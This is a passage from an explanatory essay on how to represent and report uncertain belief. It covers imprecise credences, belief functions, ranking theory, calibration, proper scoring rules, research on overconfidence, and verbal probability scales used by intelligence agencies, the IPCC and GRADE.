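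- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Suppose you know that you will be offered two bets on rain, one immediately after the other. Bet A pays $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. Bet B pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You care only about money, and you will learn nothing about the weather between the offers. Accepting both bets gains you $5 for certain, so it seems irrational to reject both. Someone with a precise credence *p* in rain would not reject both unless they ignored that credence. Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars, so they would reject it only if *p* is at least 0.6. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars, so they would reject it only if *p* is at most 0.4, and no value of *p* meets both conditions.

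Now suppose your credence in rain is a range from 0.1 to 0.8. Three possible rules give the following results for each bet on its own.

| Rule | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive: reject an option only if every member of the committee prefers the same alternative | Optional | Optional |
| Worst case: compare the lowest expected values | Reject (−$5) | Reject (−$7.50) |
| Midpoint: act as if the credence were 0.45 | Accept (+$3.75) | Accept (+$1.25) |

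The permissive rule allows you to reject both bets and so pass up a certain $5. The midpoint rule avoids this, but Elga thinks it makes the range pointless. If evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is odd for that evidence to require you to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. The midpoint rule also brings back the problem of the cubes, since a range of lengths and the corresponding range of volumes have midpoints that describe different cubes.

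Elga also considers rules that connect the two choices. One rule would narrow your range when you reject A, so that you will accept B. But a rule like this could require you to become more confident of rain when you put on a raincoat, although your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Another rule would commit you to accepting B once you have rejected A. Elga answers that the rejected bet can't matter if you care only about money, because accepting or rejecting B has the same consequences as it would if nobody had ever offered you A.

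In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a commenter defends imprecise credences by arguing that someone who knows nothing about two sports teams may reasonably refuse to bet on either at odds of 2:1. If they know that both bets are on offer, however, they should take both and profit whichever team wins. This is surely right if they decide on both bets at once. In Elga's case they decide on one at a time, so the defence works only if they have some reason to carry out their plan when the second bet arrives. Elga thinks a plan gives them no such reason. Others hold that sticking to plans is part of being rational, partly because people who do so get more of what they want.

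Thinking ahead offers another way out that does not depend on commitment. Elga accepts in a correction to his paper, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that someone who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will take both bets. If you accept A, you will also accept B, because taking both guarantees $5 and rejecting B risks a loss. If you reject A, you will reject B too and end up with nothing. You therefore accept A, because $5 is better than nothing. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga has not shown that every imprecise rule fails.

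However, the worst-case rule has its own strange consequence, which is that people will sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose the friend with the covered coin offers you a bet that wins £12 if it landed heads and loses £10 if it landed tails. Before you see the coin, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth £1 on average. Once you see which word faces up, your credence ranges from 0 to 1, so the worst case is a loss of £10 and you will refuse the bet. You should therefore be willing to pay up to £1 not to look.

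Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They defend rules that permit someone to reject both of Elga's bets. One can add that people may choose among permissible options on other grounds, such as keeping a promise, without inventing a number to break the tie. But this helps only when other grounds exist, and in Elga's example only money matters.

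Elga's argument therefore establishes less than his paper's title suggests. It shows that someone with imprecise credences must sometimes accept a drawback: a rule that permits passing up a certain gain, a commitment to past plans, or a reason to avoid information. Precise credences avoid these drawbacks but require people to choose a number that their evidence does not support more than nearby numbers. For someone who makes many connected bets, precision seems the better choice. The argument has less force against a researcher who reports a range, because she is not choosing whether to take Bets A and B. But a reader who has to act on her report, and whose decision would change at some figure within that range, will still want to know which figure to start from.

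### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a different way to represent ignorance, in which some of a person's support is not assigned to any one answer. In the case of the stolen phone, Jake and Barbara are the only suspects, and a passer-by says he saw Jake take it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that he had a clear view, in which case Jake did it, and a 40% chance that he did not, in which case his report is not evidence either way. Their theory assigns 0.6 to "Jake" and the other 0.4 to "Jake or Barbara". The support for Barbara is 0 because no evidence points to her specifically.

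Now a neighbour says she saw Barbara take it, and there is a 30% chance that the neighbour had a clear view. We treat the reports as independent and multiply the chances.

| | Neighbour had a clear view (0.3) | Neighbour did not (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by had a clear view (0.6) | Impossible (0.18) | Jake (0.42) |
| Passer-by did not (0.4) | Barbara (0.12) | Jake or Barbara (0.28) |

They can't both have had a clear view, so we discard the 0.18 probability that they did and divide the other probabilities by the remaining 0.82. The support for Jake is about 0.51 and the support for Barbara about 0.15. These add up to 0.66, and the missing 0.34 is the portion that the evidence doesn't assign to either suspect. With ordinary probabilities, we would have to divide the 0.34 between the suspects, using some starting credence in each.

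For a well-tested coin, heads and tails each get support of about 0.5. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, each gets 0. The theory therefore clearly distinguishes even odds from ignorance, but like a range, it doesn't determine which bets to accept. Its rule for combining evidence can also give startling results when the evidence conflicts. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that neither has ruled out, so its combined support is 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Bayes' rule would give the same answer if each doctor's evidence really did exclude the other's diagnosis. The example therefore partly shows the danger of ruling things out completely, but the theory's rule makes such errors easy to miss because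 it discards conflict.

### Ranks instead of probabilities

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory has degrees of belief but also keeps full belief. It gives each proposition a rank, a whole number that measures how firmly a person disbelieves it. A rank of 0 means they don't disbelieve it at all. A person believes a proposition when its negation has a rank above 0. A proposition and its negation can't both have ranks above 0, and the rank of "A or B" is the lower of the ranks of A and B.

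This handles the lottery well. Some ticket must win, so at least one ticket's winning has rank 0. The tickets are all alike, so every ticket's winning has rank 0, and nobody believes that any particular ticket will lose. Closure also holds. If "this claim is false" has rank 2 for each of the historian's 300 claims, then "at least one claim is false" also has rank 2. She therefore believes that her whole book is correct, which is harder to accept than the lottery result.

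Ranks also determine how beliefs change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* stresses that a list of someone's beliefs doesn't show how that person would revise them. Two people may both believe that Neanderthals talked, but if one ranks the negation at 1 and the other at 5, changing the second person's mind takes much stronger evidence.

But ranking theory can't distinguish even odds from ignorance. Heads and tails both have rank 0, whether someone has tossed the coin a thousand times or has never tossed it. The theory also treats probabilities of 50% and 70% alike if neither is high enough for belief, so it is of little use to a researcher who thinks that Neanderthals probably talked but does not fully believe it.

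### The Neanderthal claim in three forms

The researcher who started from odds of 1:1 reached a credence of about 78% after considering the hyoid. She could report this credence in any of the following forms. The figures are again invented.

- **As a distribution:** "If we had ten more well-preserved throat bones, I think there is a 70% chance that my credence would be 90%, and a 30% chance that it would be 50%." The average is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.
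- **As a number with its resilience:** "78%, but ten more throat bones would typically move me by about 17 points." This is the average size of the changes in the distribution, 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 28 = 16.8.
- **As an imprecise credence:** "Between 47% and 94%." This covers starting odds from 1:4 to 4:1. If she also doubts the likelihood ratio and thinks it could be anything from 1.5 to 6, the range widens to between 27% and 96%.

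A museum that has to choose between two labels can use the 78% directly. A foundation deciding whether to pay for an excavation also needs to know how far new bones would move the figure. The distribution is more useful for this than the 17-point average, because a small rise and a large fall might lead to different decisions. The range is useful to readers who don't share the researcher's starting odds, if she says where it came from. Otherwise they can't tell whether the 47% comes from doubt about a bone or from a colleague's scepticism.

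## Testing whether confidence is accurate

A museum that relies on a researcher's 78% confidence that Neanderthals talked needs some reason to trust her figures. Learning whether Neanderthals talked would give it very little reason, because a single outcome can refute only a credence of 0 or 1. If they did talk, a critic could say that 78% was too low, and if they did not, the researcher could answer that she had allowed a 22% chance of that.

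A large set of credences is easier to test. Suppose someone gives 70% to each of ten unrelated claims. Even if 70% of such claims are true in the long run, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer of these ten will be true. With 10,000 claims, chance has much less effect, and the number of true ones will be between 6,910 and 7,090 95% of the time. If only 6,000 are true, the person was almost certainly too confident. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) introduce calibration by contrasting one claim with 10,000.

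Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The person is overconfident if fewer are true and underconfident if more are.

Good calibration can be worth very little, though. Someone who knows that half the statements in a quiz are true can say "50%" to every one without reading them and be perfectly calibrated. But their answers show no discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones.

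### The Brier score

The Brier score measures both qualities at once. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for grading weather forecasts. In its usual modern form, it is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own scores run from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1.)

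Suppose three people judge the same ten claims, five of which are true.

- Anna gives all ten claims 50%. Every squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, so her score is 0.25.
- Ben gives 80% to five claims, of which four are true, and 20% to the other five, of which one is true. He is off by 0.2 on eight claims and by 0.8 on two. His score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16.
- Cara agrees with Ben but rounds his answers to yes and no, which count as 100% and 0%. She has no error on eight claims and the largest possible error on two, so her score is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20.

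In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts.

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is the share of claims that are true multiplied by the share that are false, so it is the same for everyone who judges the same claims. We find the other two parts by grouping the claims according to the credence a person gave them. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's credence and the share of its claims that are true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all the claims that are true. Both averages weight each group by its number of claims.

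| | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cara | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Discrimination in this sense depends only on how the credences sort the claims, not on their values. Someone who reversed Ben's answers, saying 20% where he said 80% and vice versa, would have the same discrimination of 0.09 but a large calibration error of 0.36 and a score of 0.52. Anyone who knew to reverse these answers would find them as useful as Ben's.

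### What a yes-or-no report costs

Cara does worse than Ben only because she expresses more certainty than her accuracy justifies. A reader who knows that four in five statements are true when she says yes, and one in five when she says no, can treat her answers as 80% and 20% without losing any information.

That works because Ben used only two levels of confidence. Suppose instead that he gives 60% to ten claims, of which six are true, and 90% to ten others, of which nine are true. His score is then 0.165. If he rounds all twenty to "yes", five of the yeses are wrong and his score is 0.25. A reader who knows that 75% of his yeses are true can treat each of them as 75%, which lowers the score to about 0.188. The reader can't recover the rest of the loss, because the yeses don't show which claims Ben gave 60% and which he gave 90%. This illustrates Jeffrey's complaint that full belief throws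 away good information.

How much this matters depends on how finely people can distinguish levels of confidence. A later section describes how much accuracy a group of forecasters lost when their estimates were rounded.

### Scores that make honesty pay

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", or stating something other than what they believed. His score has this property. Suppose a person's credence in a claim is 0.7 and they report some number *r*. The score they should expect is

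0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)²,

which is lowest when *r* is 0.7. The same algebra works for any other credence. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities under which people always expect to do best by reporting their real credence.

In Understanding Uncertainty's *Do you know what you know?*, a quiz from statisticians at the University of Cambridge, people choose one of two answers and say how confident they are in it. The quiz uses a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.

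| Stated confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if right | 0 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 |
| Points if wrong | 0 | −11 | −24 | −39 | −56 | −75 |

Milder penalties would encourage exaggeration. Under the quiz's rule, someone who is 70% confident can expect 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 24 = 4 points if they say so, but 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 75 = −5 if they claim 100%. If each extra 10% of confidence instead added 5 points to both the reward and the penalty, the quiz would in effect score plain distance from the truth, the measure that defenders of the accuracy argument reject because it rewards exaggeration. According to Understanding Uncertainty, some studies have used a rule like this, so their participants had a reason to overstate their confidence.

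Another proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score. If a person gave probability *p* to what turned out to be true, the penalty is −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0 for someone who was certain and right, and 1 for someone whose credence was 50%. Anna's average penalty is 1 bit and Ben's is about 0.72. Cara's is infinite because she twice gave a probability of 0 to the truth.

The two rules differ most at the extremes. Giving 99% to a false claim brings a Brier penalty of 0.980, and giving it 99.9% raises the penalty only to 0.998. Under the logarithmic score, the penalties are 6.6 and 10 bits. The logarithmic score therefore seems better suited to claims that people call "known", where the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters. Its infinite penalty also fits Bayes' rule, under which someone with a credence of 0 can never learn that they were wrong. But that penalty means one misread question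 can outweigh a thousand good answers, so the Brier score may be more sensible in ordinary use.

A proper scoring rule encourages people to report their true confidence only if they want a good score on average. In a contest where only the best score wins a prize, a person may do better by exaggerating their confidence and hoping to be lucky.

### How well calibrated people are

Weather forecasters have the longest records. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions he had graded by how sure he was. Of the predictions graded "almost certain", 98.5% came true, as did 93.8% of those with "normal probability" and 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. The surer he was, the more often he was right, although a reader might not have guessed that his "doubtful" predictions usually came true. By the late 1960s American forecasters were giving percentages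 for rain. For the period immediately after each forecast, these differed from how often it rained by only about 3 points on average.

In a typical experiment on confidence, participants saw a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. They chose one and rated their confidence in it from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed this research in 1976 and concluded that people were overconfident in most tasks. The errors were larger when people had to estimate quantities. Participants gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true number, but between 20% and 50% of the true numbers fell outside them.

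Overconfidence also seemed to depend on difficulty. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychologists and students used personality test results to judge whether each of 200 hospital patients was there for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. The undergraduates were right 70% of the time, but their average confidence was 78%. On the easiest cases, though, the participants were right 87% of the time and only 83% confident. Later experiments confirmed this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. People tended to be overconfident when they got less than about 75% of a set of questions right, and underconfident on easier sets.

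Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets, and were no better calibrated about their own subject than about general knowledge.

### How later work revised these findings

In the 1990s several psychologists argued that the choice of questions had caused much of the overconfidence. Quiz writers like surprising answers. If you don't know which of two countries has more people, you might reasonably guess the one you hear about more often, but a quiz writer may pick a pair for which that guess is wrong.

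To test this idea, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gathered results from 130 groups of participants who had answered two-choice general knowledge questions. Some groups answered questions about items drawn at random from a defined set, such as all German cities above a certain size. The others answered questions that researchers had selected in some other way.

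| | Selected questions (95 groups) | Random questions (35 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Right answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident on the selected and random questions, and their confidence was about right on the random ones. The random questions may simply have been easier, which could explain the difference. When Juslin and colleagues compared sets of equal difficulty, on which people got about 65% right, people were overconfident by 10 points on selected questions and 5 on random ones. The choice of questions therefore seems to explain a good part of the overconfidence on hard sets, but not all of it.

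They also argued that the hard-easy effect was largely a statistical illusion. Suppose someone's confidence averages 75% and they would also get 75% right in the long run. If bad luck gives them 70% on a test, they will look overconfident by 5 points and the test will look hard. If good luck gives them 80%, the reverse happens. The ends of the scale have a similar effect, because slightly careless reporting can only move people who are certain down from 100% and people who are guessing up from 50%.

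In the random-question data from the researchers' own laboratory, overconfidence fell by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in the share of right answers. After they corrected for both problems, the drop was about 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

This criticism applies to two-choice questions, not to the findings about ranges. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes research by Albert Mannes and Don Moore that supports those findings. The more confident participants were in an estimate, the less they adjusted it in response to feedback about their accuracy. Excessive certainty about quantities is probably the best-supported form of overconfidence.

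Dorst (2020) argues in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* that even real miscalibration can be rational. Suppose an urn holds 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed coins. Someone will draw one coin and toss it 100 times. You should be 60% confident that each toss will land heads, but either all 100 will or none will, so you are certain to be badly calibrated even though you have made no mistake. A malicious examiner could also make you miscalibrated by taking a set of claims on which you are well calibrated and secretly removing the true ones.

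The museum cares more about whether the researcher's figures are accurate than whether she is rational. But the cause of an error affects how to correct it. If people are right only 60% of the time when they say they are 80% confident because a quiz was full of trick questions, telling them to be less confident in general would make them underconfident about ordinary questions.

### Training and feedback

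People need to compare their credences with the answers to find out whether they are well calibrated. Thinking about it is not enough, because someone who gives 80% to each of 50 claims and follows the rules of probability must expect 40 of them to be true, even if they are overconfident.

Feedback makes people's confidence more accurate, at least on the task in question. In a 1958 experiment by Adams and Adams, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. After each of five sessions, the researchers showed them how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Thirteen of them were better calibrated in the last session than in the first, and the average error fell by 48%. Among six people who saw only a tally of the confidence levels they had used, the average error rose by 36%.

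It is less clear how far such training carries over to other questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. About a third of their participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training.

Years of ordinary feedback may not be enough to make confidence accurate. Tournament chess players have public ratings that change with their results, yet *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* reports that 3,388 of them put their true ability an average of 89 points above their rating. A player who really was that much better than an equally rated opponent would outscore them by nearly two to one. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed, so even if they had been expecting to improve, most were too optimistic.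 The top-rated players judged themselves accurately. *Unskilled and optimistic* found that competitive bridge players kept predicting better results than they achieved, although they learned after every session how accurate their predictions had been. Perhaps people find it harder to be realistic about their own success than about their knowledge of synonyms.

Training can also improve calibration without making anyone's judgments more informative. Oskamp trained some of his students in calibration, and their average confidence fell from 78% to 74%, but they were still right about the patients only 68% of the time. In the extreme case, a trainee could learn to answer like Anna. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore suggest giving trainees a separate score for discrimination.

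Feedback based on too few claims can also mislead. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who assigns 20% confidence to claims that have a 35% chance of being true, and 80% confidence to claims that have a 70% chance. On a test of 100 claims, this person can have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated.

### Asking students how sure they are

Some educators have proposed marking exams by confidence as well as correctness. Suppose three students each get eight of ten two-choice questions right, and the teacher marks them with the point system from the Cambridge quiz.

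| | Stated confidence | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | 80% on all ten | 9 |
| George | 100% on six, all right, and 50% on four, of which two are right | 15 |
| Hana | 100% on all ten | 5 |

George and Hana would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. But George knows which answers he can rely on and which he needs to look up, while Hana will act on her two mistakes without checking, a difference that would matter a great deal if they were training to be nurses.

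Real students can do well at this. In a 1974 experiment by Joan Sieber, 20 students divided 100% among the four possible answers to each question in a college exam. They put everything on one answer about three quarters of the time, and 98.7% of those answers were right. These students knew that the score would not affect their grade. Another group, whose grade did depend on the score, put everything on one answer 90% of the time and seemed less well calibrated, although Sieber had too little data to be sure. If the difference is real, a proper scoring rule does not guarantee careful reports when the score affects the grade.

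A student's stated confidence is also rather unstable. Defays (2025), in *From a Measure of Confidence*, cites an experiment by Dieudonné Leclercq in which people rated their confidence in the same answers twice on a six-level scale. In more than half of cases, they chose a different level the second time. Defays therefore treats stated confidence as an imperfect measurement of how well a person knows the answer.

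### When people say "don't know"

If people cannot give steady numbers, they may still be able to sort claims into true, false and don't know. Their answers might be more stable than in a forced choice between true and false, because they can set aside claims they would otherwise have to guess about. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) tested this in four experiments. The title refers to Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns".

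In the first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart, without knowing in advance about the second test. Half of the students chose between "true" and "false". The others chose between "100% sure it's true", "100% sure it's false" and "not 100% sure either way". Because three options allow more ways to change an answer than two, the researchers made the comparison fair by measuring how consistently the second group used "100% sure it's true" versus the other two answers, doing the same for "100% sure it's false", and averaging the two results.

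| Type of statement | Consistency with two answers | Consistency with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as "The Uruguayan flag has red in it" | 82% | 90% |
| Categories, such as "An olive is a fruit" | 82% | 81% |
| The student's own life, such as "I have met a celebrity" | 88% | 86% |

The third answer helped only with general knowledge. Students who were unsure of a fact gave the same answer a week later about 80% of the time, but when they were unsure about categories or their own lives, they did so only about half the time.

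The other experiments support this result. In the second, 62 students judged whether 132 items belonged to categories such as fruit, sport or furniture, and judged them again two weeks later. Their consistency was 83.2% with two possible answers and 83.6% with three, and the experiment was probably large enough to detect a difference of two points. In the third, 44 students judged a new set of facts along with statements about their moral and religious beliefs and their ambitions. In the fourth, 40 students judged facts, categories and their own likes and dislikes on a four-point scale from "100% sure it's true" to "100% sure it's false". In both the third and fourth experiments, reserving some answers for complete certainty made students more consistent only about facts.

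Some students went from being completely certain that a statement was true to being completely certain that it was false, or the reverse. This happened in 4% to 7% of judgments about categories and 1% to 3% of judgments about facts.

Hampton and colleagues explain the difference by how people arrive at "don't know". Someone who has never seen the Uruguayan flag searches their memory, finds nothing and says they are unsure, and the same thing happens a week later. But everyone knows something about olives, so people weigh the reasons for and against calling an olive a fruit and check whether the balance passes some threshold. Asking them to be completely sure raises the threshold but doesn't make the weighing more consistent. This explanation predicts some exceptions. People who have never heard of euglena, a single-celled organism, should be consistently unsure whether it is an animal. People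 should also be consistently unsure whether they wore a blue shirt on a particular day years ago.

The experiments measured consistency, not accuracy, and a person can be consistently wrong. The choice of statements is another reason for caution. Whether an olive is a fruit depends partly on vague wording, and no one had a systematic way to choose typical statements about students' lives or beliefs.

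If the explanation is right, however, a scheme of true, false and don't know works best for people who have no relevant information. Someone who has never thought about Neanderthals can consistently answer "don't know". A researcher who has weighed the bones and the genomes has to decide whether her evidence passes the threshold for "true" or for "false", and small changes in how she judges it may change her answer. If she gives a probability instead, it may also change, but a reader can see that a change from 88% to 92% is small. If the threshold for "true" is 90%, the same change turns "don't know" into "true".

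The third answer can also discard more information than a forced choice. If "true" and "false" both require near certainty, Ben must answer "don't know" to all ten of his claims. A reader who treats each "don't know" as 50% will get Anna's score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.20 from Cara's yes-or-no answers.

### Which claims to count together

A good calibration record can depend on which claims are grouped together. Suppose a doctor has 70% confidence in each of ten claims about history and ten claims about medicine, and nine of the history claims and five of the medical claims are true. Overall, 14 of the 20 claims are true, or 70%, so the doctor looks perfectly calibrated despite being underconfident about history and overconfident about medicine.

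In a 1960 study by Frank Clarke, five people listened to words through background noise and said how sure they were of what they had heard. They appeared well calibrated across all the words. But when Clarke looked at the words separately, he found that people tended to be overconfident about the ones that were hard to make out and underconfident about the clearer ones.

The wording of a claim can also affect how well calibrated a forecaster appears. In a study of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters meant to count a trace of rain (less than a hundredth of an inch) as rain. Some of their forecasts looked well calibrated if traces counted, but too high if they did not.

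The Brier score partly answers the objection, because it averages over single claims and requires no grouping. The doctor's score is 0.21. Someone who gave 90% to the history claims and 50% to the medical ones would score 0.17, so the doctor's failure to tell the two subjects apart raises the score. Grouping affects only how we divide the score into parts. If we treat the twenty claims as one group, the doctor has no calibration error and no discrimination. If we separate them by subject, calibration error and discrimination are both 0.04 and cancel out, so the score stays at 0.21.

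The score still depends on which claims are in the test. A forecaster in a desert can get an excellent score by saying every day that it almost certainly won't rain. People who want to compare two forecasters should therefore give them the same questions, or compare each with someone who always states how often such claims are true. They should also decide how to group the claims before they see the results. Otherwise someone can look for a grouping that makes a forecaster's record look good or bad.

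It is still unclear which record is relevant to a single new claim. The claim that Neanderthals talked belongs with claims about extinct humans, with claims about language and with everything else the researcher has put at 78%, and her calibration may differ between these groups. It seems best to use the claims most like the new one, but a narrower group contains fewer claims, so its record depends more on luck. The narrowest group, claims about whether extinct species talked, may contain no claims that anybody has been able to check.

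## Stating confidence in words, grades and numbers

Accurate confidence is of little use if readers misunderstand the words that express it. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said later that they had expected people to read this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and the invasion failed.

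*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells this story and adds that in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. Nobody can know whether "30%" would have changed Kennedy's mind, but "more likely to fail than to succeed" would have been enough to prevent this particular misunderstanding. That phrase belongs to a scale with only two steps. It is harder to say how much a writer gains by using more.

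### Seven terms for intelligence reports

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national intelligence estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, had met the same problem ten years before the Bay of Pigs. A 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In his CIA paper *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent wrote that their duty had been to decide how likely the attack was and then find words that conveyed exactly that judgment. He proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases, such as about 93% for "almost certain" and about 75% for "probable".

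The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, gives them an official list of this kind in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Each of the list's seven terms has a range of probabilities and a synonym, such as "remote" or "highly probable". Later amendments have not changed the terms.

The directive also calls for analysts to state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, which depends on the quantity and quality of their sources and their understanding of the topic. Confidence in this sense is close to what Keynes called the weight of evidence. To keep it separate from the probability of the claim, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

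In practice, analysts often do not distinguish probability from confidence. A 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election printed a list of probability terms but, as Friedman and colleagues point out, used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could take this to mean that the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable, or that it thought the claim equally probable but had weaker sources.

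### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, makes the same distinction more fully. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out one scale for likelihood and another for confidence, and the panel still used both in its sixth assessment, completed in 2023. The likelihood scale has seven terms, like the directive's, but the ranges are different.

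| Directive 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

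A claim with a probability of 60% is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale. At 85%, it is "very likely" to the analyst and "likely" to the scientist. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a claim with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who sees "likely" can therefore rule out lower probabilities but not higher ones.

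To assign a confidence level, IPCC authors first judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They combine these judgments into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", which are not meant as probabilities. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two judgments and give no confidence level. They normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. The guidance forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, so it treats the well-tested coin and the bent coin differently.

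Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, when evidence and understanding are "overwhelming". Even this elaborate system therefore allows for something like "known".

IPCC authors have found the system hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, mentions complaints that authors used the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence levels often come from expert judgment rather than a procedure others could repeat. Readers learn little from a label such as "medium confidence" if two teams with the same evidence would choose different labels.

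Many organisations that write guidelines for doctors use a third scheme, GRADE. It rates the certainty of a body of evidence about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results, small samples or evidence that bears only indirectly on the question. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

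A GRADE rating describes how far to trust an estimate, so it resembles the IPCC's confidence scale more than its likelihood scale. But reviewers often turn the ratings into ordinary words. They write that a drug reduces pain when certainty is high, that it *probably* does when certainty is moderate, and that it *may* when certainty is low. "Probably" here reflects the quality of the evidence, whereas in Directive 203 it means a probability of 55% to 80%.

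### The Neanderthal claim on each scale

Suppose the researcher whose credence is 78% has to report under each scheme.

| Scheme | Her report |
|---|---|
| Directive 203 | "Neanderthals likely talked", with a separate sentence giving her confidence, perhaps as low or moderate |
| IPCC | "Neanderthals talked (medium confidence)", probably with no likelihood |
| GRADE | "The evidence on whether Neanderthals talked is very uncertain" |

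The last two rows involve some guesswork. Another team might call the evidence limited, and GRADE was not designed for extinct species. But all the evidence about Neanderthal speech is indirect, so a high rating seems ruled out.

All three reports are compatible with 78%, but they would give readers very different impressions. Nobody could tell from the GRADE version which answer the evidence favours. The word "likely" does convey that, but it would also be correct at 56%. The IPCC version omits the probability because the evidence is weak, which keeps readers from relying too heavily on a number. But a museum that must choose between two labels needs that number more than any other, and will have to guess it with less expertise than the researcher has.

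### How readers understand the words

These comparisons assume that readers know the official meanings. Mastrandrea, who helped develop the IPCC scale, told Marketplace (2013) that without definitions, people give "very different answers" about the probabilities meant by terms such as "likely" or "very likely".

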